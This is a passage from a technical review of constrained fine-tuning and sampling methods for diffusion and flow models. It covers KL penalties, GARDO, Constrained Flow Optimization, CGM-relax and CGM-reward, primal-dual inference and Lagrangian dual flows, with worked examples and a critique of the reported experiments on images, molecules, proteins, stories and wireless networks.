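| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Without a KL penalty, the model follows prompts much better, but its images look worse and resemble one another more. The penalty avoids most of this damage, but the GenEval score is lower. Because the two models have different GenEval scores, the comparison cannot show whether the penalty prevents hacking or only slows it down.

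Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, compared runs with and without the KL penalty at similar rewards. The images showed similar hacking, so they conclude that KL regularisation mainly changes how long hacking takes to appear. They compared the images visually and did not measure hacking numerically, but the tilted distribution makes the result plausible. Tilting multiplies the probabilities of two images with the same score by the same factor, whether the score reflects real quality or a flaw in the reward model.

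Thresholds can keep training from raising a reward too far, as Moskovitz and colleagues found for text, but they do not control how the model reaches the required reward. Suppose 90% of a model's images score 0, 5% score 1 because they are better, and 5% score 1 only because they are oversaturated. Requiring an average score of 0.5 raises each high-scoring group to 25%, so oversaturated images become five times as common. A second constraint could keep oversaturated images at 5%, so the better images would have to make up 45%. This works only if the developer knows about the oversaturation and can measure it.

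Adding rewards covers more faults, but not all of them. Liang and colleagues found that training on GenEval alone produced the requested objects with simplified or missing backgrounds. Adding HPS as a second reward restored richer scenes. It also delayed reward hacking and made it milder, but hacking could still become dominant with long enough training, so they recommend stopping early. They used fixed reward weights, so the experiment does not test whether requiring a minimum HPS score would have prevented the later decline.

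GARDO instead looks for individual images whose training reward is suspiciously high. It ranks each image within its batch by the training reward and by two other reward models, then applies the KL penalty to images that rank much higher on the training reward. He and colleagues report that penalising about 10% of the images is enough. GARDO also updates the reference model during training and favours varied outputs, which helps explain its high diversity score. Even so, its HPSv3 score remains below the starting model's. It also depends on the two other reward models to identify suspicious images, so it would not penalise a fault that neither detects.

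## What can replace plain dual updates in diffusion and flow models?

In the last section's Stable Diffusion experiments, training ended before some multipliers had settled. Several newer methods enforce constraints on diffusion and flow models differently. Constrained Flow Optimization adds a quadratic penalty to the multiplier term. Calibrating Generative Models uses a penalty alone, or computes the multipliers before training. Primal-dual inference updates the multiplier λ during generation, and Lagrangian dual flows give each output its own multiplier.

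These methods need functions that score an output, and none of them trains directly on preference pairs. An engineer with preference data would first have to fit reward and cost models, as in Safe RLHF.

### The augmented Lagrangian

Under a plain dual update, a violation has no effect on training until λ has grown. The augmented Lagrangian, a method from 1969, adds a penalty that acts at once. Write J(π) for the reward minus the KL penalty. For a given λ, the method maximises

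$$J(\pi) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\Big[\max\Big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[c]-b+\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\Big)\Big]^2,$$

where κ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. It then adds κ(E[c] − b) to λ, keeping λ at or above zero.

The penalty makes the updates much more stable. In the first section, when the costs were ten times larger, plain updates with a step size of 1 alternated forever between λ = 3.3 and λ = 0. With κ = 1, the first augmented Lagrangian update moves λ from 0 to 0.034, which is correct to two significant figures.

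However, the penalty depends on the average cost of all outputs, while most fine-tuning algorithms for diffusion and flow models require a reward that can be computed for each output separately.

### Five steps of Constrained Flow Optimization

Gutjahr, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Flow Optimization via Sequential Fine-Tuning for Molecular Design*, get around this by penalising each sample separately. They write the multiplier as a negative number. With its sign reversed to match the notation used here, each round of Constrained Flow Optimization (CFO) has five steps:

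1. Define a new reward for single outputs:

$$f(y) = r(y) - \frac{\kappa}{2}\Big[\max\Big(0,\;c(y)-b+\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\Big)\Big]^2.$$

2. Fine-tune the model on f, with the usual KL penalty towards the pretrained model.
3. Sample outputs from the new model and estimate the gap G between their average cost and the threshold.
4. Change λ to λ + κG, keeping it between zero and a fixed ceiling.
5. Multiply κ by a growth factor, such as 1.25, unless a measure of progress has improved enough since the previous round.

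The textbook measure of progress in step 5 is the smaller of −G and λ/κ, which is zero only if the constraint holds and either the slack or λ is zero. The paper prints G instead of −G, so the rule as printed can raise κ merely because a model that already meets the limit has moved closer to it.

Any algorithm for KL-regularised fine-tuning can do step 2. Gutjahr and colleagues mainly use Adjoint Matching, which carries the gradient of the reward backwards along each sampled trajectory and trains the model to follow it. This requires differentiable rewards and costs. Adjoint Matching samples with a noise schedule that makes the finished output independent of the starting noise, which removes the obstacle described in the last section to reaching the tilted distribution. They also test DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method that needs only the values of the rewards and costs.

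### Squaring each violation changes the problem

Two samples are enough to show how CFO's penalty differs from the classical one. Take a threshold of 0, κ = 2 and λ = 0:

| Costs of the two samples | Average cost | Classical penalty | CFO penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and −1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |

The classical penalty depends only on the average cost of the samples. CFO's penalty is never smaller, and it grows when the costs are uneven, because a safe sample cannot offset a harmful one. In this respect CFO is closer to RePO than to an average constraint.

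The difference can also leave CFO at the wrong solution. In the running example with κ = 2, CFO starts by subtracting 1 from the reward of answer A. The best model for the new reward gives A a probability of 0.42 and has an average cost of −0.155. Since this cost is below the limit, λ stays at zero. Because κ never falls, CFO stops there with an objective of 1.186, below the constrained optimum of 1.251. The classical method would reach the optimum from the same starting values.

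An engineer could get the same gradient as the classical penalty by training on r − wc, where w = max(0, λ + κ(E[c] − b)) and E[c] is the current model's average cost. The weight w has to be updated as the model changes.

### What the CFO theorems cover

Gutjahr and colleagues prove two results. If the fine-tuning error in step 2 stays bounded, any model the rounds converge to violates the average limit as little as possible, so it is feasible if any feasible model exists. If the error also shrinks to zero, the limiting model is the best feasible one. They acknowledge that the error rarely shrinks to zero in real fine-tuning.

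The theorems describe the classical method, because their proofs square the average violation, while CFO's algorithm squares each sample's violation. The feasibility result probably still holds for CFO. The average cost can be at or below the limit only if some outputs are, and a strong enough penalty shifts the model towards those outputs. The optimality result doesn't hold, since the running example meets its conditions and CFO still doesn't reach the optimum.

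### Molecules with a limit on energy

The main experiment fine-tunes FlowMol, a flow model that generates drug-like molecules. The reward is the dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule. The constraint caps the average energy, a proxy for chemical stability, at −80 hartrees (Ha). Neural networks predict both quantities during training.

| Model | Dipole moment (debye) | Average energy (Ha) | Valid molecules |
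|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.55 | −77.9 | 34% |
| Adjoint Matching, reward only | 8.37 | −78.3 | 4% |
| CFO with Adjoint Matching | 8.39 | −82.3 | 9% |
| DiffusionNFT, reward only | 8.30 | −78.7 | 17% |
| CFO with DiffusionNFT | 8.27 | −80.7 | 16% |

CFO meets the limit with both algorithms and loses almost no reward. With Adjoint Matching, it took 44.5 minutes to run six rounds of ten gradient steps, compared with 40.25 minutes for the same number of steps on the reward alone. A separate quantum-chemistry calculation confirmed the energies and gave an even higher dipole moment than the networks had predicted. Of CFO's individual molecules, 61.4% met the limit.

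The comparison with fixed weights is less conclusive. Gutjahr and colleagues tried 18 weights between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶, and only 0.1 and 0.5 produced models that met the limit with a reward close to CFO's. They conclude that manual tuning is unreliable and takes about 18 times as much computation. But an engineer could use binary search instead of trying every value.

CFO's adaptive updates may also have contributed little. With the multiplier λ fixed at zero, the dipole moment was 8.39 and the energy was −81.9 Ha. When κ was not allowed to grow, the results were 8.33 and −82.2 Ha. Starting κ anywhere from 0.1 to 10 made little difference either. The shape of the penalty could explain this, since a linear weight keeps rewarding lower energy far below the limit, whereas a squared violation stops mattering once a molecule is safely under it. A single fixed quadratic penalty might therefore have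 done as well, but no experiment held both λ and κ constant.

The energy limit also does not test whether a molecule is chemically valid, and validity fell from 34% to 9% with Adjoint Matching. In another experiment, Gutjahr and colleagues replaced the energy limit with a learned validity score and allowed at most 30% of molecules to fail. The predicted failure rate dropped from 53% to 39%, still above the limit, and the predictions did not match the true failure rate.

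On a simpler two-dimensional problem, splitting 6,000 gradient steps into three rounds left an average violation of 0.40, while splitting them into 20 rounds left 0.12. Using 100 rounds reduced the violation only to 0.10 and lowered the reward from −4.75 to −5.91, because each round had too few steps to train the model well.

### CGM-relax uses a penalty alone

In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) study constraints that require an average to equal a target exactly, such as a requirement that 50% of a model's stories about lawyers have a female main character. Of the models that satisfy E[cᵢ] = bᵢ for every statistic cᵢ, they look for the one closest to the reference model. There is no separate reward to maximise. A multiplier may be negative because an average can miss its target in either direction.

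Their first method, CGM-relax, replaces the constraints with a squared penalty and minimises

$$\sum_i\big(\mathbb{E}[c_i]-b_i\big)^2 + w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where w is a fixed weight. Unlike CFO, it squares the average. Squaring the average of a small batch would give too large a penalty, so the method subtracts an estimate of the sampling variance. With two samples and a target of 0, the corrected estimate is simply the product of their two costs. For costs of 1 and −1 it is −1, which is a poor estimate on its own but correct on average over many batches.

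CGM-relax always stops slightly short of the target, because at the optimum each average misses by w/2 times its multiplier. If 50% of the reference model's outputs belong to a class and the target is 80%, the best model reaches 74.6% with w = 0.1 and 79.3% with w = 0.01. A smaller w lets the model move further from the reference. Smith and colleagues choose w by trying a range of values, each of which requires a training run.

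An augmented Lagrangian, which they use as a comparison method in their simulations, can remove this error without reducing w. It adds a multiplier and updates it after each round, so the model has to be trained in rounds. In the example with w = 0.1, exact optimisation would bring the share to 74.6%, 78.8% and 79.7% in the first three rounds.

Training requires each sample's likelihood and the gradient of that likelihood, but the statistics do not have to be differentiable. If a diffusion model's sampler adds noise, the likelihood of the whole denoising path can be used instead of the sample's likelihood.

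### CGM-reward computes the multipliers first

The second method, CGM-reward, finds the multipliers from scored reference samples, much as MoCAN does for language models. It then fine-tunes the model towards the resulting tilted distribution. This takes a single training run with no penalty weight to choose.

With many constraints, the first stage can fail because no reweighting of the available samples meets every target. Smith and colleagues show this with a diffusion model whose outputs have k independent coordinates, each positive half the time. The target for each coordinate is to be positive 80% of the time, and they search for the multipliers using 100,000 samples.

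A reweighting can meet these targets only if at least one sample has 80% or more of its coordinates positive. At k = 30, about 72 of the 100,000 samples should meet this condition. Some mixture of samples must also reach exactly 80% in every coordinate. At k = 100, the chance that any sample has enough positive coordinates is about 1 in 18,000. In the simulations, the multipliers were usually undefined beyond 30 constraints.

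CGM-relax removed most of the error with up to 1,000 constraints. It draws new samples during training, so it works even if the reference model has not produced outputs that meet the targets. But it moved further from the reference than necessary, and the excess grew in proportion to the number of constraints. CGM-relax did better than CGM-reward even when CGM-reward had the exact multipliers, so CGM-reward has weaknesses besides missing multipliers.

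Both methods work less well on rare outputs. When the goal was to halve the probability of a rare class, they removed 80–90% of the squared error if the class made up 1% of outputs, but only about 50% if it made up 0.1%. At 0.1%, a batch of 100 samples usually contains no example of the class. A limit on rare harmful outputs would have the same problem.

### Proteins, animals and children's stories

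Protein-design models produce too few structures with beta strands, a common way for a protein chain to fold. Smith and colleagues used 99 constraints to match the mix of structures in natural proteins. CGM-relax cut the distance to the natural mix nearly fivefold for Genie2, a diffusion model, and twofold for ESM3-open, a masked language model. Adding more noise during sampling also made Genie2's proteins more varied, but 74% of the designs then failed a plausibility check, compared with 14% after CGM-relax. CGM-reward worked only when the number of constraints was cut to 15, and its improvements were smaller.

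The image experiment used TarFlow, a model with exact likelihoods. About 36% of its wildlife pictures showed lions and under 7% showed foxes or wolves. The constraints required equal shares of six animals. CGM-relax reduced the proportion of images that would have to change class to reach equal shares (the total variation distance) from 0.306 to 0.101. But the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better, rose from 15.9 to 21.0. About 8% of the new images showed animals outside the wildlife class, and some blended several animals. CGM-reward failed to correct the shares.

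The language-model experiment balanced the gender of characters in children's stories written by Gemma-2-9B-IT. At first, only 18% of its stories about a lawyer featured a woman. Each profession had its own constraint, so an excess of women in one profession could not offset a shortage in another. CGM-relax reduced the imbalance by up to 94%. Among six professions left out of training, four became more balanced and two became less so, which shows that meeting the constraints on some prompts does not ensure they hold on others.

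### Updating λ during denoising

CFO and CGM set the model's behaviour during training. In *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference*, Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro (2026) instead train one network for many values of λ and search for the right value while sampling. The network receives the noisy output, the noise level and λ, and predicts the score function for the corresponding tilted distribution.

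Primal-dual inference (PDI) starts from a batch of pure noise samples that share one multiplier. At each denoising step it does the following:

1. Predict the score function for the current λ.
2. Use that prediction to move every sample one step towards a clean output.
3. Use the same prediction to estimate the clean output behind each noisy sample, and compute the average cost of these estimates.
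4. Use that average in the usual dual update of λ.

Each step needs only one network evaluation per sample, as in ordinary sampling. The limit applies to the batch average, so PDI would not correct two samples with costs of 1 and −1. When a user requests a single output, there is no meaningful average to constrain.

The cost estimates are biased, especially early on. Suppose a noisy sample is equally likely to have come from a clean value of 1 or −1, and the cost is the square of that value. The estimated clean value is the mean, 0, so the estimated cost is 0 although the true cost is 1.

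Hadou and colleagues prove that λ nevertheless approaches its optimal value up to a remaining error. They also compare PDI's outputs with those of an ideal sampler that knows the optimal λ from the start. If T is the number of denoising steps, then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{PDI}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ideal}}\big) \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right) + O\!\left(\frac1T\sum_{t}(\chi_t^2+\delta_t^2)\right) + O(e^2).$$

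Here χ is the error in estimating clean outputs, δ is the sampling error and e is the error in the network's predictions. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the first term. More steps alone may not remove the other terms, because clean outputs are hard to estimate at high noise levels.

PDI uses a uniform distribution over a bounded set as its reference instead of a pretrained generator, so the reward and cost functions alone define the target. Hadou and colleagues train the network by drawing candidate outputs and weighting them according to those functions. Applying PDI to a pretrained image generator would require including that generator's likelihood in the weights, or finding some other way to use what it has learned about realistic images.

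### Tests of primal-dual inference

The main test allocates transmission power among 200 users of a wireless network. The objective is a high total data rate, and each user must receive an average rate of at least 0.6. Users interfere with one another, so a good solution alternates between allocations that favour different users.

| Method | Average rate | Users above the minimum | Total shortfall |
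|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 85.6% | 8.43 |
| PDI | 2.80 | 95.5% | 1.25 |
| Primal-dual Langevin | 2.64 | 96.2% | 1.36 |
| Projection at each step | 2.59 | 91.9% | 3.61 |
| Training on expert solutions | 2.48 | 99.3% | 0.14 |

PDI keeps most of the unconstrained rate, but 4.5% of users still fall below the minimum. Training on expert solutions protects users better but lowers the total rate more. Hadou and colleagues say the Langevin and projection methods lose rate because they enforce the limits on every sample. That explanation fits projection, but elsewhere they describe primal-dual Langevin, which updates λ during a random walk, as a method for average constraints.

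Freezing λ at its final value or at its average over the denoising steps increased the total shortfall. In theory, the optimal λ should work just as well when fixed, so the increase suggests that either the multiplier had not converged or changing it partly compensates for other errors. The choice of noise schedule also mattered, since two of the four schedules tested failed to produce feasible samples.

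PDI adapted better to changes in the minimum rate than a model whose multiplier was fixed during training. That model became competitive only after an extra training stage at its final multiplier, which took more than ten times as many outer training iterations as PDI.

A portfolio test with 500 assets and 521 constraints gave less clear results. PDI met the limits on variance, slightly violated the limits on economic sectors, and had a higher expected return than the Langevin and projection methods. But an equal split among all assets, which badly violated the diversification constraint, had an expected return of 0.221, higher than any sampler achieved even without constraints. None of the tests used images, text or human preferences.

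### A separate multiplier for every sample

Kurtz and Davydov (2026), in *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows*, also update multipliers during sampling, but each sample has its own and must satisfy the constraint by itself. The method uses a pretrained flow model without changing it. Let τ run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished output, and let v be the model's velocity. To enforce c(y) = b, the sampler follows

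$$\frac{dy}{d\tau} = v(y,\tau) - \nabla c(y)\big[\lambda+w\,(c(y)-b)\big], \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{d\tau} = \frac{c(y)-b}{(1-\tau)^2}.$$

The term with w is an ordinary penalty, which on its own leaves an error because the model's velocity can keep pushing the sample away from the constraint. If that push has strength 1, the gradient of c is 1 and w is 10, the sample settles about 0.1 away from the target. The multiplier grows until it cancels the push, and dividing by (1 − τ)² makes it grow faster near the end of sampling. For a limit c(y) ≤ b, an extra non-negative variable represents the slack.

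Kurtz and Davydov prove that the violation shrinks to zero by the end of sampling if the functions are smooth, the trajectory stays bounded, and the gradient of the cost doesn't vanish or change too much along the way. The gradient condition could fail for a harm classifier, whose output may be almost flat when the classifier is confident. Their implementation can also finish with two correction steps that move the output onto the constraint.

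The method guarantees only feasibility. It does not aim for a tilted distribution, so its outputs may be less varied or realistic than before. For two samples with costs of 1 and −1 and a limit of 0, it would change the first even though their average already meets the limit.

### Choosing between the methods

The table compares what each method requires. "Gradients" refers to gradients of the reward or cost with respect to the output.

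| Method | Training | Likelihoods | Gradients | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFO | Several rounds within one budget | Depends on the fine-tuning algorithm | Needed for Adjoint Matching, not for DiffusionNFT | Average limit, with a penalty on each sample |
| CGM-relax | One run for each penalty weight | Needed, for whole paths in diffusion models | Not needed | Average equal to a target |
| CGM-reward | One run | Needed, for whole paths in diffusion models | Not needed | Average equal to a target |
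| PDI | One new network for many values of λ | A formula for the target, up to a constant | Not needed | Average limit over a batch |
| Lagrangian dual flows | None | Not needed | Needed | Limit or target for every sample |

Lagrangian dual flows suit a smooth rule that every output must obey, such as a robot's path avoiding an obstacle. For a limit on an image generator's average harm, CFO with DiffusionNFT can use a cost model that returns only a number, but this method may be stricter than the limit requires. CGM-relax can use the same cost model and squares the average, as the classical method does. Its penalty would have to apply only when the average is above the limit. Otherwise, training would push a model that is safer than required back towards the limit.
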